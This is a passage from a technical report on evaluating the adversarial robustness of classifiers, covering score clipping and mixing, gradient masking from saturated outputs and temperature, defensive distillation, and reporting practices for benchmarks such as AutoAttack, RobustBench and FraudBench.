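| Clipped scores | 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The same clipping therefore makes the detector look better under one rule and worse under the other. In the extreme case, an attack pushes every negative's score above every positive's, so the AUC is 0. If all these scores lie above the ceiling, clipping makes them equal, and the AUC with half credit for ties is 0.5. Mixing preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the AUC, apart from rounding.

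Ties also limit the false positive rates an operator can choose. Suppose 3 percent of negatives sit at the ceiling. A threshold at or below the ceiling flags all of them, and a higher threshold flags nothing. The operator can then keep the false positive rate within 1 percent only by flagging nothing, which makes the robust true positive rate zero. The original scores might have separated the highest-scoring 1 percent of negatives from the rest.

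Plotting software can hide this problem by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points of the ROC curve. If 60 percent of positives also sit at the ceiling, the line runs from the origin to a true positive rate of 60 percent at a false positive rate of 3 percent. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the line shows a true positive rate of 20 percent, but an operator would have to flag a random third of the inputs at the ceiling to achieve that.

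If a classifier with a reject option answers only when its confidence is at least 0.995, and the software clips scores at 0.99, the classifier rejects every input. Its confidence-thresholded robust test error is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

### Clipping before averaging

The invariance condition assumes that the operator compares the clipped score itself with τ. Randomized smoothing can average the scores of many noisy copies, and clipping those scores first can change the average. Suppose 90 percent of the copies score 1 and 10 percent score 0.05. The average is 0.905, which is positive at τ = 0.9. If the scores are first clipped to [0.01, 0.99], the average is 0.896, which is negative, even though τ is well inside the permitted range.

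A floor does more damage when it is above a very low threshold, because every input then gets the same label. Suppose a safety filter clips each score to at least 0.001, averages the scores and uses τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Every average is at least 0.001, so the filter labels every possible input unsafe. Its certified radius is infinite and the proof is valid, but its labels don't distinguish unsafe inputs from safe ones.

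An evaluator might not notice that the floor is above the threshold, because the standard formula still gives an ordinary-looking radius. If an input's noisy copies all score 0.001, the lowest score the filter can give, the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(0.001) − Φ⁻¹(τ)) is 0.82σ. If the filter counts votes instead and the floor is above the threshold for a single vote, all copies vote "unsafe" and the sampling cap α^(1/n) keeps the reported radius finite. In both cases, including a few harmless inputs in the test set would reveal the problem.

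### When a floored log loss stops rewarding the truth

A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives these definitions and notes that the cost of a decision at one threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the threshold have the same cost. The ordinary log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper.

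Two results seem to disagree about how a floor affects the log loss. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the evaluator clips every report to [η, 1 − η], and the best clipped report is the permitted value closest to the true probability. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to forecast events, allows any report from 0 to 1 and shows that a floored log score is not proper. Its score floors the probability of the outcome that occurs at 0.001 but has no ceiling.

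The missing ceiling explains the difference. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.002 and the floor is 0.001. The expected losses are:

| Report | Clipped at both ends | Floor only, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (the truth) | 0.01443 | 0.01443 |
| 0 | 0.01481 | 0.01382 |

If the event happens, a report of 0 has a loss of 6.9 under both versions. If it does not happen, the loss is zero under the version without a ceiling and 0.001 under the other, which treats the report as 0.001. That small loss applies 99.8 percent of the time, which is enough to make the expected loss from reporting 0 higher than the expected loss from reporting the true probability.

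Ye and colleagues prove that reporting 0 gives a lower expected loss than reporting the true probability q when q is below the floor η. The problem extends somewhat above the floor, because reporting 0 has expected loss −q log η, which is lower than the expected loss of reporting q whenever q is below about 2.7η. For a floor of 0.001, this affects decisions only at thresholds below 0.0027 or above 0.9973. *RCProb* and PyTorch also have no ceiling, but their floors are so low that this hardly matters. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by training with the Brier score.

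If a forecaster may only report values from η to 1 − η, the single best report is the permitted value closest to the true probability. If the forecaster may report any value and the evaluator clips it at both ends, reporting the true probability is always optimal, but other reports do equally well when the true probability is outside the limits. For example, if the true probability is 0.0005 and η is 0.001, reports of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 all have the same loss. Clipping at both ends therefore keeps the log loss proper but not strictly proper.

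Mixing inside the loss rewards exaggerated probabilities, because the expected loss is lowest when the mixed value equals the true probability. With λ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, the best report is 0.944, the same value as the shifted crossing point. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends treating the mixing as part of the classifier instead of the loss. The classifier then reports the mixed score, and the ordinary log loss rewards making that score truthful. The paper also shows that mixing raises the average log loss by at most −log(1 − λ), which is 0.02 for λ = 0.02. This small increase is worth accepting to rule out infinite losses, provided that the operator also compares τ with the mixed score.

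### Floors and wrong labels

Wrong labels are another reason to clip extreme probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share ν of the recorded outcomes are wrong, clipping lowers the expected log loss, and the best floor is 2ν/(1 + 2ν). They cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent for automatically resolved questions, and at 5 percent the best floor is about 0.09.

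Uniform mixing reduces expected log loss more than clipping does in this setting. If the true probability is p, the recorded label is positive with probability (1 − 2ν)p + ν, which is the mixed score with λ = 2ν. At ν = 0.05, the expected log loss is 0.550 for truthful scores, 0.545 with the best clipping and 0.543 with mixing.

Such a floor helps predict the recorded labels, not the true ones. An operator who wants to act when the true probability reaches 0.9 should compare the unmixed score with τ. With the mixed score, the operator would not act until the true probability reached 0.944, only because some test labels were wrong.

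### Effects by metric

For flooring with renormalisation, the table gives the two-class case unless it says otherwise.

| Metric | Clipping to [η, 1 − η] | Uniform mixing with λ | Flooring and renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy and stability at τ | Unchanged if η < τ ≤ 1 − η; otherwise all inputs are positive, or none | Equal to the original values at threshold (τ − λ/2)/(1 − λ) | Unchanged if η ≤ τ ≤ 1 − η; with more classes, positive decisions can turn negative |
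| Size of the log-odds | At most log((1 − η)/η) | Smaller for every score except 0.5; at most log((2 − λ)/λ) | At most log(1/η) |
| Worst-case log loss | At most −log η | At most −log(λ/2) | At most log((1 + η)/η) |
| Worst-case Brier score | Changes by less than 2η | Changes by less than λ | Changes by less than 2η |
| AUC | Depends on the tie rule | Unchanged | Unchanged; can change with more classes |
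| Robust true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate | Zero if too many negatives sit at the ceiling | Unchanged | Unchanged; can change with more classes |
| Certified radius of an averaged score | Infinite and meaningless if τ ≤ η | Infinite and meaningless if τ ≤ λ/2 | Infinite and meaningless if τ ≤ η/(1 + η) |
| Best report under the log loss | The truth, but not uniquely beyond the limits | More extreme than the truth | The truth between η and 1 − η; more extreme beyond |

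## Saturated outputs that make a classifier look robust

Clipping can stop an attack from finding the worst-case score, even though it doesn't change true robust accuracy when τ lies between the floor and the ceiling. An evaluator who counts every example the attack fails to push across τ as robust will then overestimate robust accuracy. Rounding and extreme confidence can have the same effect.

### A flat output gives an attack no direction

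Projected gradient descent can follow the gradient of the log-odds, but many implementations follow the gradient of the score or the log loss. With two classes and exact arithmetic, all three gradients produce the same steps, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. A tiny gradient therefore works as well as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the attack doesn't move.

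Suppose a positive example has a score of 0.9999, or log-odds of 9.21. The threshold is τ = 0.5, and the software clips scores at 0.999. The classifier is linear with 3,072 equal weights that sum to 100, so a perturbation of ε = 0.1 can lower the log-odds by up to 10. The true worst-case score is 0.31, which is below the threshold, so the decision is not robust.

An attack on the log-odds with a step size of 0.025 crosses the threshold on its fourth step:

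9.21 → 6.71 → 4.21 → 1.71 → −0.79.

An attack on the clipped score never takes its first step, because all inputs near the example have the same clipped score, 0.999, and the gradient is therefore zero. It stays zero until the log-odds fall by 2.30, to 6.91. One step in the right direction would lower them that far, but a random starting point typically shifts them by only about 0.1, so restarts hardly help.

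### Rounding to exactly 1

Computers round scores even when nobody clips them. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a score within half that distance of 1 rounds to exactly 1. At a log-odds of 18,

1 − s = 1 / (1 + e^18) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸,

and the stored score is 1. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is s − 1, which the computer now evaluates as zero. This happens above a log-odds of about 17.3 with 32-bit numbers, 37.4 with 64-bit numbers and only 8.3 with 16-bit numbers.

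Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. A negative example with a log-odds of −18 has a score of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic stores accurately, and its gradient does not underflow until the log-odds falls to about −87. An attack on a classifier with a single output can therefore stall on confident positives but succeed on equally confident negatives, which inflates only the robust true positive rate.

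A softmax over two logits delays the problem. The gradient has one component for each logit, p₁ − 1 for the true class and p₂ for the other. The first rounds to zero once the logits are about 17 apart, but the second stays nonzero until they are at least 87 apart.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gaps that large in ordinary networks with no defence against attacks. The networks decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 98, and the gradient was exactly zero. For a similar image with a gap of 37, it was not. On one network the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 images tested. The table shows that network's measured robust accuracy under the same attack with two different objectives:

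| ℓ∞ radius | Attack on the log loss | Attack on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

At a radius of 255/255, the adversary can replace any image with any other, including a blank bubble with a filled one, so a robust accuracy of 100 percent is impossible.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this error involves temperature, a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

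Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for the training images. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the operator runs the second network at temperature 1. In early tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that most of this gain came from the scale of the logits. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual because the softmax divides them by T. When T is set back to 1, the logits are still large but are no longer divided. The average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. A gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of about 500, and e^(−500) rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so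 the computed gradient is zero.

In the original tests of defensive distillation on handwritten digits, raising the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 91 to 0.5 percent. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" introduced an attack that used the difference between logits and succeeded on every image. With this attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with T (−0.05).

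Distillation may still have had a small real effect. The average ℓ2 change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But these are the smallest changes that one attack found, so the true gain could be smaller.

### Overconfident text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same illusion in text classifiers. They made two copies of a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, changing only the temperature. A very low temperature made one copy overconfident, and a very high one made the other underconfident. With two classes and a threshold of one half, changing the temperature doesn't change any decision, so all three versions have the same accuracy on clean reviews, 89.0 percent, and the same true robust accuracy.

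Four standard attacks, which change words or characters, gave very different results. The table shows accuracy after each attack, in percent:

| Version | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, attacker calibrates | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Underconfident | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
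| Underconfident, attacker calibrates | 31.5 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| Underconfident, attacker searches for the best temperature | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The attacker calibrates the model by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled reviews, then attacks the rescaled model and tries the resulting texts on the unmodified one. This removed nearly all of the overconfident copy's apparent robustness. For the underconfident copy, the attacker had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage. That copy's average confidence was 0.5000007, about twelve 32-bit rounding steps above one half, so rounding had erased much of the information about which words matter.

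TextFooler and PWWS rank the words in a text by their influence on the model's output and use the ranking to choose which ones to change. The original and overconfident versions of the model should give similar rankings, but the average rank correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

This can also happen without anyone deliberately adjusting the temperature. Raina and colleagues traced one case to a training method that rescales every gradient to the same length, which made the network overconfident. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5 percent, apparently three times as good as the ordinary network's, but fell to 18.4 percent after calibration. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 1, can also hide gradients and inflate measured robustness.

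### A claim about training at high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, report that training at a high temperature makes image classifiers robust to projected gradient descent. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures, then ran and attacked them at temperature 1. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255, and the second attack, C&W, is based on Carlini and Wagner's work:

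| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The true robust accuracy at T = 100 is at most 37.3 percent, because an example fails if any attack succeeds on it. Even the rise from 19.2 percent at T = 1 to 37.3 percent may not be a real gain in robustness. C&W missed many failures at T = 1, where it left 19.2 percent of images correctly classified but projected gradient descent defeated every image.

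Defensive distillation made the gradients vanish by combining training at a high temperature with testing at 1. Xuan and colleagues use the same combination, which casts doubt on their argument that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. The jump between T = 10 and T = 30 also looks more like a rounding limit than a gradual gain. For example, a logit gap of 8 would become 80 at T = 10, which 32-bit arithmetic can handle, and 240 at T = 30, which it cannot.

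Their own explanation is that high-temperature training places an image about equally far from all the wrong classes, so the attack is pulled toward all of them at once. That would also be a failure of the search. They concede that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class, but they treat these as a separate matter, even though robust accuracy counts any misclassification within the perturbation bound, whichever kind of attack finds it.

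Several tests could distinguish a real gain in robustness from a stalled attack. The simplest is to divide the logits by the training temperature and repeat projected gradient descent. An evaluator could also attack the logit difference for each of the nine wrong classes, and count how many images have a zero gradient at the first step. Xuan and colleagues plotted logits before and after the attack and found that they barely moved at high temperatures, which could mean either that the network was robust or that the attack had stalled.

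### Objectives that do not saturate

The most direct remedy is to attack the log-odds. Their gradient does not contain the factor s − 1, so a score near 1 does not shrink it. With several classes and a threshold on class k, the log-odds are z_k minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(z_j) over the other classes. The weights on the other classes in the gradient always add up to 1, however confident the network is.

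A related objective, the difference-of-logits ratio, divides the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. A two-class model has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and used the plain difference as the attack objective.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the log loss but rescale the logits before every step. The basic version divides them by the gap between the top two, which it treats as a constant. The new gap is 1, so the top probability is at most e/(1 + e), or 0.73, and the gradient cannot round to zero at the output. Their refined version recalculates the best scale at each step. The table compares 100-step attacks on three defended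 CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 with a much longer ensemble of attacks. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Training method | Log loss | Logit difference | Difference-of-logits ratio | Rescaled log loss | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.1% | 40.1% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.2% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
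| MMA | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 39.8% |

For the first network, changing the objective cut the measured robustness nearly in half. For the last network, both logit objectives did slightly worse than the log loss, and the failure rate under each of the four single attacks was at least seven points lower than under the ensemble.

None of these objectives helps if the saturation is deeper in the network. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined networks designed to have saturated internal units. Most of their gradients were zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network and were probably rounding errors.

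### Correcting the temperature

Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature brings the probabilities into a range where they respond to small changes. The attacker needs the logits or probabilities that contain the same information. If an interface returns only clipped scores, every score above the ceiling gives the same log-odds, and no temperature can restore the differences.

An evaluator who rescales the log-odds must also rescale any threshold other than one half, because keeping the original threshold would test a different decision. For example, dividing the log-odds by 10 changes a threshold of τ = 0.9 to 0.555, because its log-odds fall from 2.197 to 0.22.

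Dividing the logits by the temperature T doesn't always correct the problem. Carlini and Wagner found that a simple attack that takes a single large step still failed on distilled networks after this change, and they could not explain why. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that a higher temperature partly restored a different attack, model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model. Raising a defended model's temperature from 4 to 35 increased the attack's accuracy from 29 to 84 percent, compared with 90 percent on an undefended model.

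### Attacks without gradients

An attack that needs no gradient can work where the gradient is zero, but many such attacks still rely on changes in the score, so they get no information when scores are clipped or rounded to the same value. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this dependence as a defence. It multiplies the logits by a random number at every query, which leaves the top class unchanged but makes the attacker's comparisons unreliable. With τ = 0.9, this would also change decisions at random, since a multiplier of 0.8 lowers a score of 0.93 to 0.89.

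Attacks that use only the final decision avoid the problem because temperature and clipping do not affect them as long as the decisions stay the same. They usually need many more queries, so a failure within a limited query budget is weak evidence of robustness.

Another option is a transfer attack, which finds adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Carlini and Wagner looked for examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide logit margin. At a margin setting of 40, these also fooled the distilled network every time. Transfer was much less effective for Raina and colleagues. On their network with rescaled training gradients, TextFooler examples transferred from the ordinary network left accuracy at 52.5 percent, compared with 18.4 percent under TextFooler after temperature correction.

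### Checks for a stalled attack

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs of a working attack. The success rate should rise with more steps and with a larger ε, gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones, and an attack with no limit on ε should always succeed. Papers on new defences still report such checks, including *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

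The last check works because, if a classifier makes each decision for at least one input and ε covers the whole input range, every perturbation set contains an input with the wrong decision, so true robust accuracy is zero. Half the range gives a weaker limit. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier makes only one decision for that grey image, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of examples for which that decision is correct.

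The ballot networks failed these checks. When Mahmood and colleagues trained one on more ambiguous marks and attacked its log loss, measured robust accuracy rose from 16.8 percent at a radius of 4/255 to 64.7 percent at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, and an attack on the logit difference reduced the measured accuracy to zero at both radii. Another network's measured accuracy stayed at 50 percent even when the radius covered the full pixel range. The starting gradient was zero for all of its filled bubbles and none of its blank ones, so the attack probably failed on every filled bubble.

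An attack can pass all these checks and still miss failures at the ε that matters. At a very large ε, even a random starting point may produce a wrong decision, so complete success there does not show that the gradient is useful at a small ε. Counting zero gradients is a more specific check, but it does not detect non-zero gradients that point in a poor direction.

### When training at high temperature moves the boundary

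Changing the temperature of a finished network cannot move its decision boundary at τ = 0.5. Changing it during training can, because it affects the weights the network learns. Raina and colleagues trained their film-review classifier at T = 200 and calibrated the temperature before every attack. The gains survived:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
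|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

They suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits of the two classes further apart, so an attack has to change them more. That cannot be the whole explanation, since multiplying every logit by 100 also widens the gap but doesn't move the boundary. More plausibly, a high temperature changes which examples influence training. Under log loss, the size of a positive example's gradient with respect to the log-odds is proportional to 1 − s. At T = 1, 1 − s is 0.007 for an example with a log-odds of 5 and 0.73 for a misclassified one with a log-odds of −1. At T = 200, the values are 0.49 and 0.50. The network therefore keeps adjusting to examples it already classifies correctly, which may move the boundary further away from them.

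The size of the gain depends on the data. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, training at T = 20 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.8 to 6.4 percent, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

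## What to fix and report so that a result can be reproduced

A stalled attack is only one reason two evaluators can get different numbers for the same classifier. *RoBIC* cites a common complaint that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack on the same model and images. It attributes this mainly to the attack's many settings, which papers rarely state. The choice of examples, the threshold, how the output is processed and the units of ε can change the result just as much.

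### Which examples count

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks and reported the survival rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified. This rate leaves out the images a network already gets wrong, just as an attack success rate computed only on detected malware leaves out the malware a detector already misses. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy times the survival rate. A network with 80 percent clean accuracy and a 60 percent survival rate has 48 percent robust accuracy, while one with 95 percent clean accuracy and a 55 percent survival rate has about 52 percent, so the two measures rank these networks in opposite orders.

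Some papers also use "robust accuracy" for a different metric. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that reads sensor data to help operators at CERN align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. The paper uses "robust accuracy" for the share of test examples whose prediction the attack failed to change, whether or not the prediction was right, which this report calls decision stability. It was 79.4 percent, with a clean accuracy of 93.9 percent. Up to 6.1 percent of the examples could be stable but wrong, so between 73.3 and 79.4 percent were both correct and unchanged.

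Evaluators should state which examples are in the denominator, how many belong to each class, and which classes the adversary attacks. Publishing the list of examples lets others use the same ones.

### Setting the threshold before the attack

The evaluator should fix τ before the attack, either at the operator's value or by applying a rule to held-out clean data. Suppose a filter runs at τ = 0.5, and an attack lowers the positives' scores to between 0.42 and 0.48 and raises the negatives' scores to between 0.30 and 0.38. The robust true positive rate is zero, but moving τ to 0.4 after the attack would make the robust true positive and true negative rates both 100 percent. The operator may decide to adopt 0.4, but the evaluator then needs new test data, because 0.4 was chosen to suit these examples.

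A threshold set to meet a target false positive rate has its own sampling error. With 1,000 clean negatives and a target of 1 percent, τ is the tenth-highest score, and the true false positive rate at τ is between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent in 95 percent of such samples. With 20,000 negatives, the range narrows to about 0.86 to 1.14 percent.

Two classifiers with the same τ may have different false positive rates. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and found that robust networks are significantly underconfident. At τ = 0.9, an underconfident network flags fewer positives even without an attack. Anyone comparing classifiers should report whether the classifiers share a threshold or a false positive rate.

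### From raw output to decision

The order of the processing steps can change decisions. Suppose the software divides log-odds by a temperature of 2 and clips scores to [0.01, 0.99], and an input has log-odds of 6:

- **Temperature first:** the log-odds become 3 and the score is 0.953, which clipping leaves alone.
- **Clipping first:** the score of 0.9975 becomes 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6. Dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.909.

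At τ = 0.93, the input is classified as positive in the first case and negative in the second. When clipping comes first, no input can score above 0.909, so the system never classifies an input as positive, even though τ lies between the floor and the ceiling.

Evaluators should list the steps in order, with the temperature, the value of η, any renormalisation, any rounding and the rule for a score of exactly τ. Rounding can change the predicted class. For example, an interface that rounds scores to two decimals turns 0.896 into 0.90, which is positive at τ = 0.9.

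Preprocessing can also change the results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a catalogue page that reproduces the project's documentation, RobustBench's software used to resize and crop a set of corrupted images that were already the right size. The maintainers removed this step in 2022, which changed the order of the top two models in the ranking for those images.

### Norm, units and storable inputs

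The same value of ε can allow different changes to an image, because networks use different input scales. *RoBIC* notes that most image networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, but some use −1 to 1 or −3 to 3. If an evaluator applies ε = 8/255 after this scaling, the adversary can change a pixel by 8 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255 when the range is 0 to 1, by 4 when it is −1 to 1, and by 1.3 when it is −3 to 3. *RoBIC* therefore measures every change on the original scale.

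Most attacks also output fractions of a step, which an 8-bit image file cannot store. The evaluator should round the attacked image, check that it is still within the limit and run the classifier again. Rounding cannot break an ℓ∞ limit of a whole number of steps, but it can break an ℓ2 limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, rounding typically adds an error with an ℓ2 length of √(3,072/12) = 16 steps, or 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. This lengthens a perturbation of 0.5 to about 0.504.

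In financial data, the scale of a perturbation usually depends on the dataset. Zeng and colleagues set ε = 0.1 after dividing each numerical field by its standard deviation. If payments have a standard deviation of $200, the adversary can change an amount by up to $20. In another dataset with a standard deviation of $500, the same ε allows a change of up to $50.

Categorical features need a separate perturbation rule. The software represents a card type as a list of zeros with a single 1, and with an ε of 0.1, the adversary can lower that 1 only to 0.9 and raise a zero only to 0.1. Zeng and colleagues enforce validity by setting the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, which always restores the original card type. Their adversary can therefore never change the card type, although a real fraudster might.

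### Attacks that produce impossible records

FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, measures performance as the area under the precision–recall curve. The table shows their results for a neural network on IEEE-CIS, a set of online card payments of which 3.5 percent are fraudulent. Random scores would give an area of about 0.035.

| Attack | Area | Valid records | Valid records with a changed decision |
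|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | – | – |
| Ignores the validity rules | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| Same attack, invalid records discarded | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| Enforces valid categories during the search | 0.079 | 45% | 93.7 |
| Also freezes fields the attacker cannot change | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |

The area falls from 0.433 to 0.075 on attacked records, none of which could exist. The third row's area of 0.433 is presumably just the clean result, because no attacked record was valid. In the fourth row, more than half of the records are still invalid. Only the last row describes an attack that someone could carry out, and there the area falls by 5 percent. This fall is smaller than the spread between training runs (0.033), and it might be larger if the adversary could change categories.

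The choice of rules can also reverse a ranking. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the neural network had an area of 0.109 on the same payments and a decision-tree model had 0.037. After Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records, the tree model had 0.548 and the network had 0.432. The network's second score is almost exactly its result without an attack, so the second ranking probably reflects ordinary performance more than robustness.

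### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard attack settles many choices at once. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence:

1. projected gradient descent on the log loss, with automatic step sizes;
2. the same method on the difference-of-logits ratio;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class;
4. Square Attack.

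RobustBench ranks networks at fixed radii using AutoAttack, which runs each of its attacks only on the images where the previous ones failed. The radii are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The ranking excludes networks with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimization loop inside the classifier, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the network much more robust. If another attack finds more failures, RobustBench also reports the lower robust accuracy.

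*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoAttack and RobustBench as still the usual reference in 2026. The RobustBench ranking seems to have changed little recently. An Ecosyste.ms page saved in early 2026 shows that the code was last changed 11 months earlier. The ten best CIFAR-10 networks listed there under ℓ∞ all date from 2023 or 2024, and the best had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent.

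*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch nearly all attacked images. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and a real attacker might try to. If a system includes a detector, the evaluator should attack the classifier and the detector together.

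AutoAttack needs two changes before it can test a binary classifier at a threshold other than one half. It counts an attack as successful when the top class changes, which for two classes means the score crosses 0.5. At τ = 0.9, it would count a positive example as robust even if its score fell to 0.6. Subtracting log(τ/(1 − τ)) from the log-odds before the attack corrects this, because the shifted log-odds cross zero where the score crosses τ. The evaluator also has to replace the difference-of-logits ratio with the plain logit difference, as for the ballot networks.

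### Software, steps and restarts

Readers can't tell how strong an attack is from its name. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine image networks. For each attack, it plots the network's robust accuracy against ε. It then draws a combined curve using the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack that matches this curve has an "optimality" of 100 percent.

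Evaluators should name the attack library and its version, because the same attack can give different results in different libraries. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack used in AutoAttack had an optimality of 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another. Cinà and colleagues often traced such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Fink and colleagues ran projected gradient descent with the same settings in Foolbox and ART. The prediction held for 79.4 percent of examples in Foolbox and 83.8 percent in ART, a difference of 13 examples out of 296.

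The number of steps can matter even more. Huang and colleagues attacked their 42 networks with 10 steps and then with 200, using five restarts for each of two step sizes. The survival rate fell from 60.1 to 8.4 percent for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points, and the survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which ones (rank correlation of −0.006).

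The longer attack took 41 hours of graphics processor time instead of about two. For evaluators who cannot run it on every network, Huang and colleagues propose a warning sign called drift. It measures how much further the ten-step attack lowers the margin than a single large step does, relative to the drop the gradient predicts. The 11 networks with the most drift were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. When 11 networks were picked by survival rate instead, only five were among those 17.

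When evaluators run several attacks, they should keep the worst result for each example instead of averaging accuracy across attacks. Suppose one attack causes errors on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another causes errors on images 31 to 70. Accuracy is 60 percent under each attack, so the average is also 60 percent, but the classifier gets only 30 images right under both. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticized for reporting such averages.

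The same rule applies within a single run. AttackBench records the best perturbation an attack finds at any step, whereas many libraries return only the last one. Saving each example's worst score, not just whether the attack succeeded, lets readers compute the result at other thresholds.

### One radius or a whole curve

Scionis and colleagues tested how much rankings depend on ε, using 20 networks for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. As ε varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

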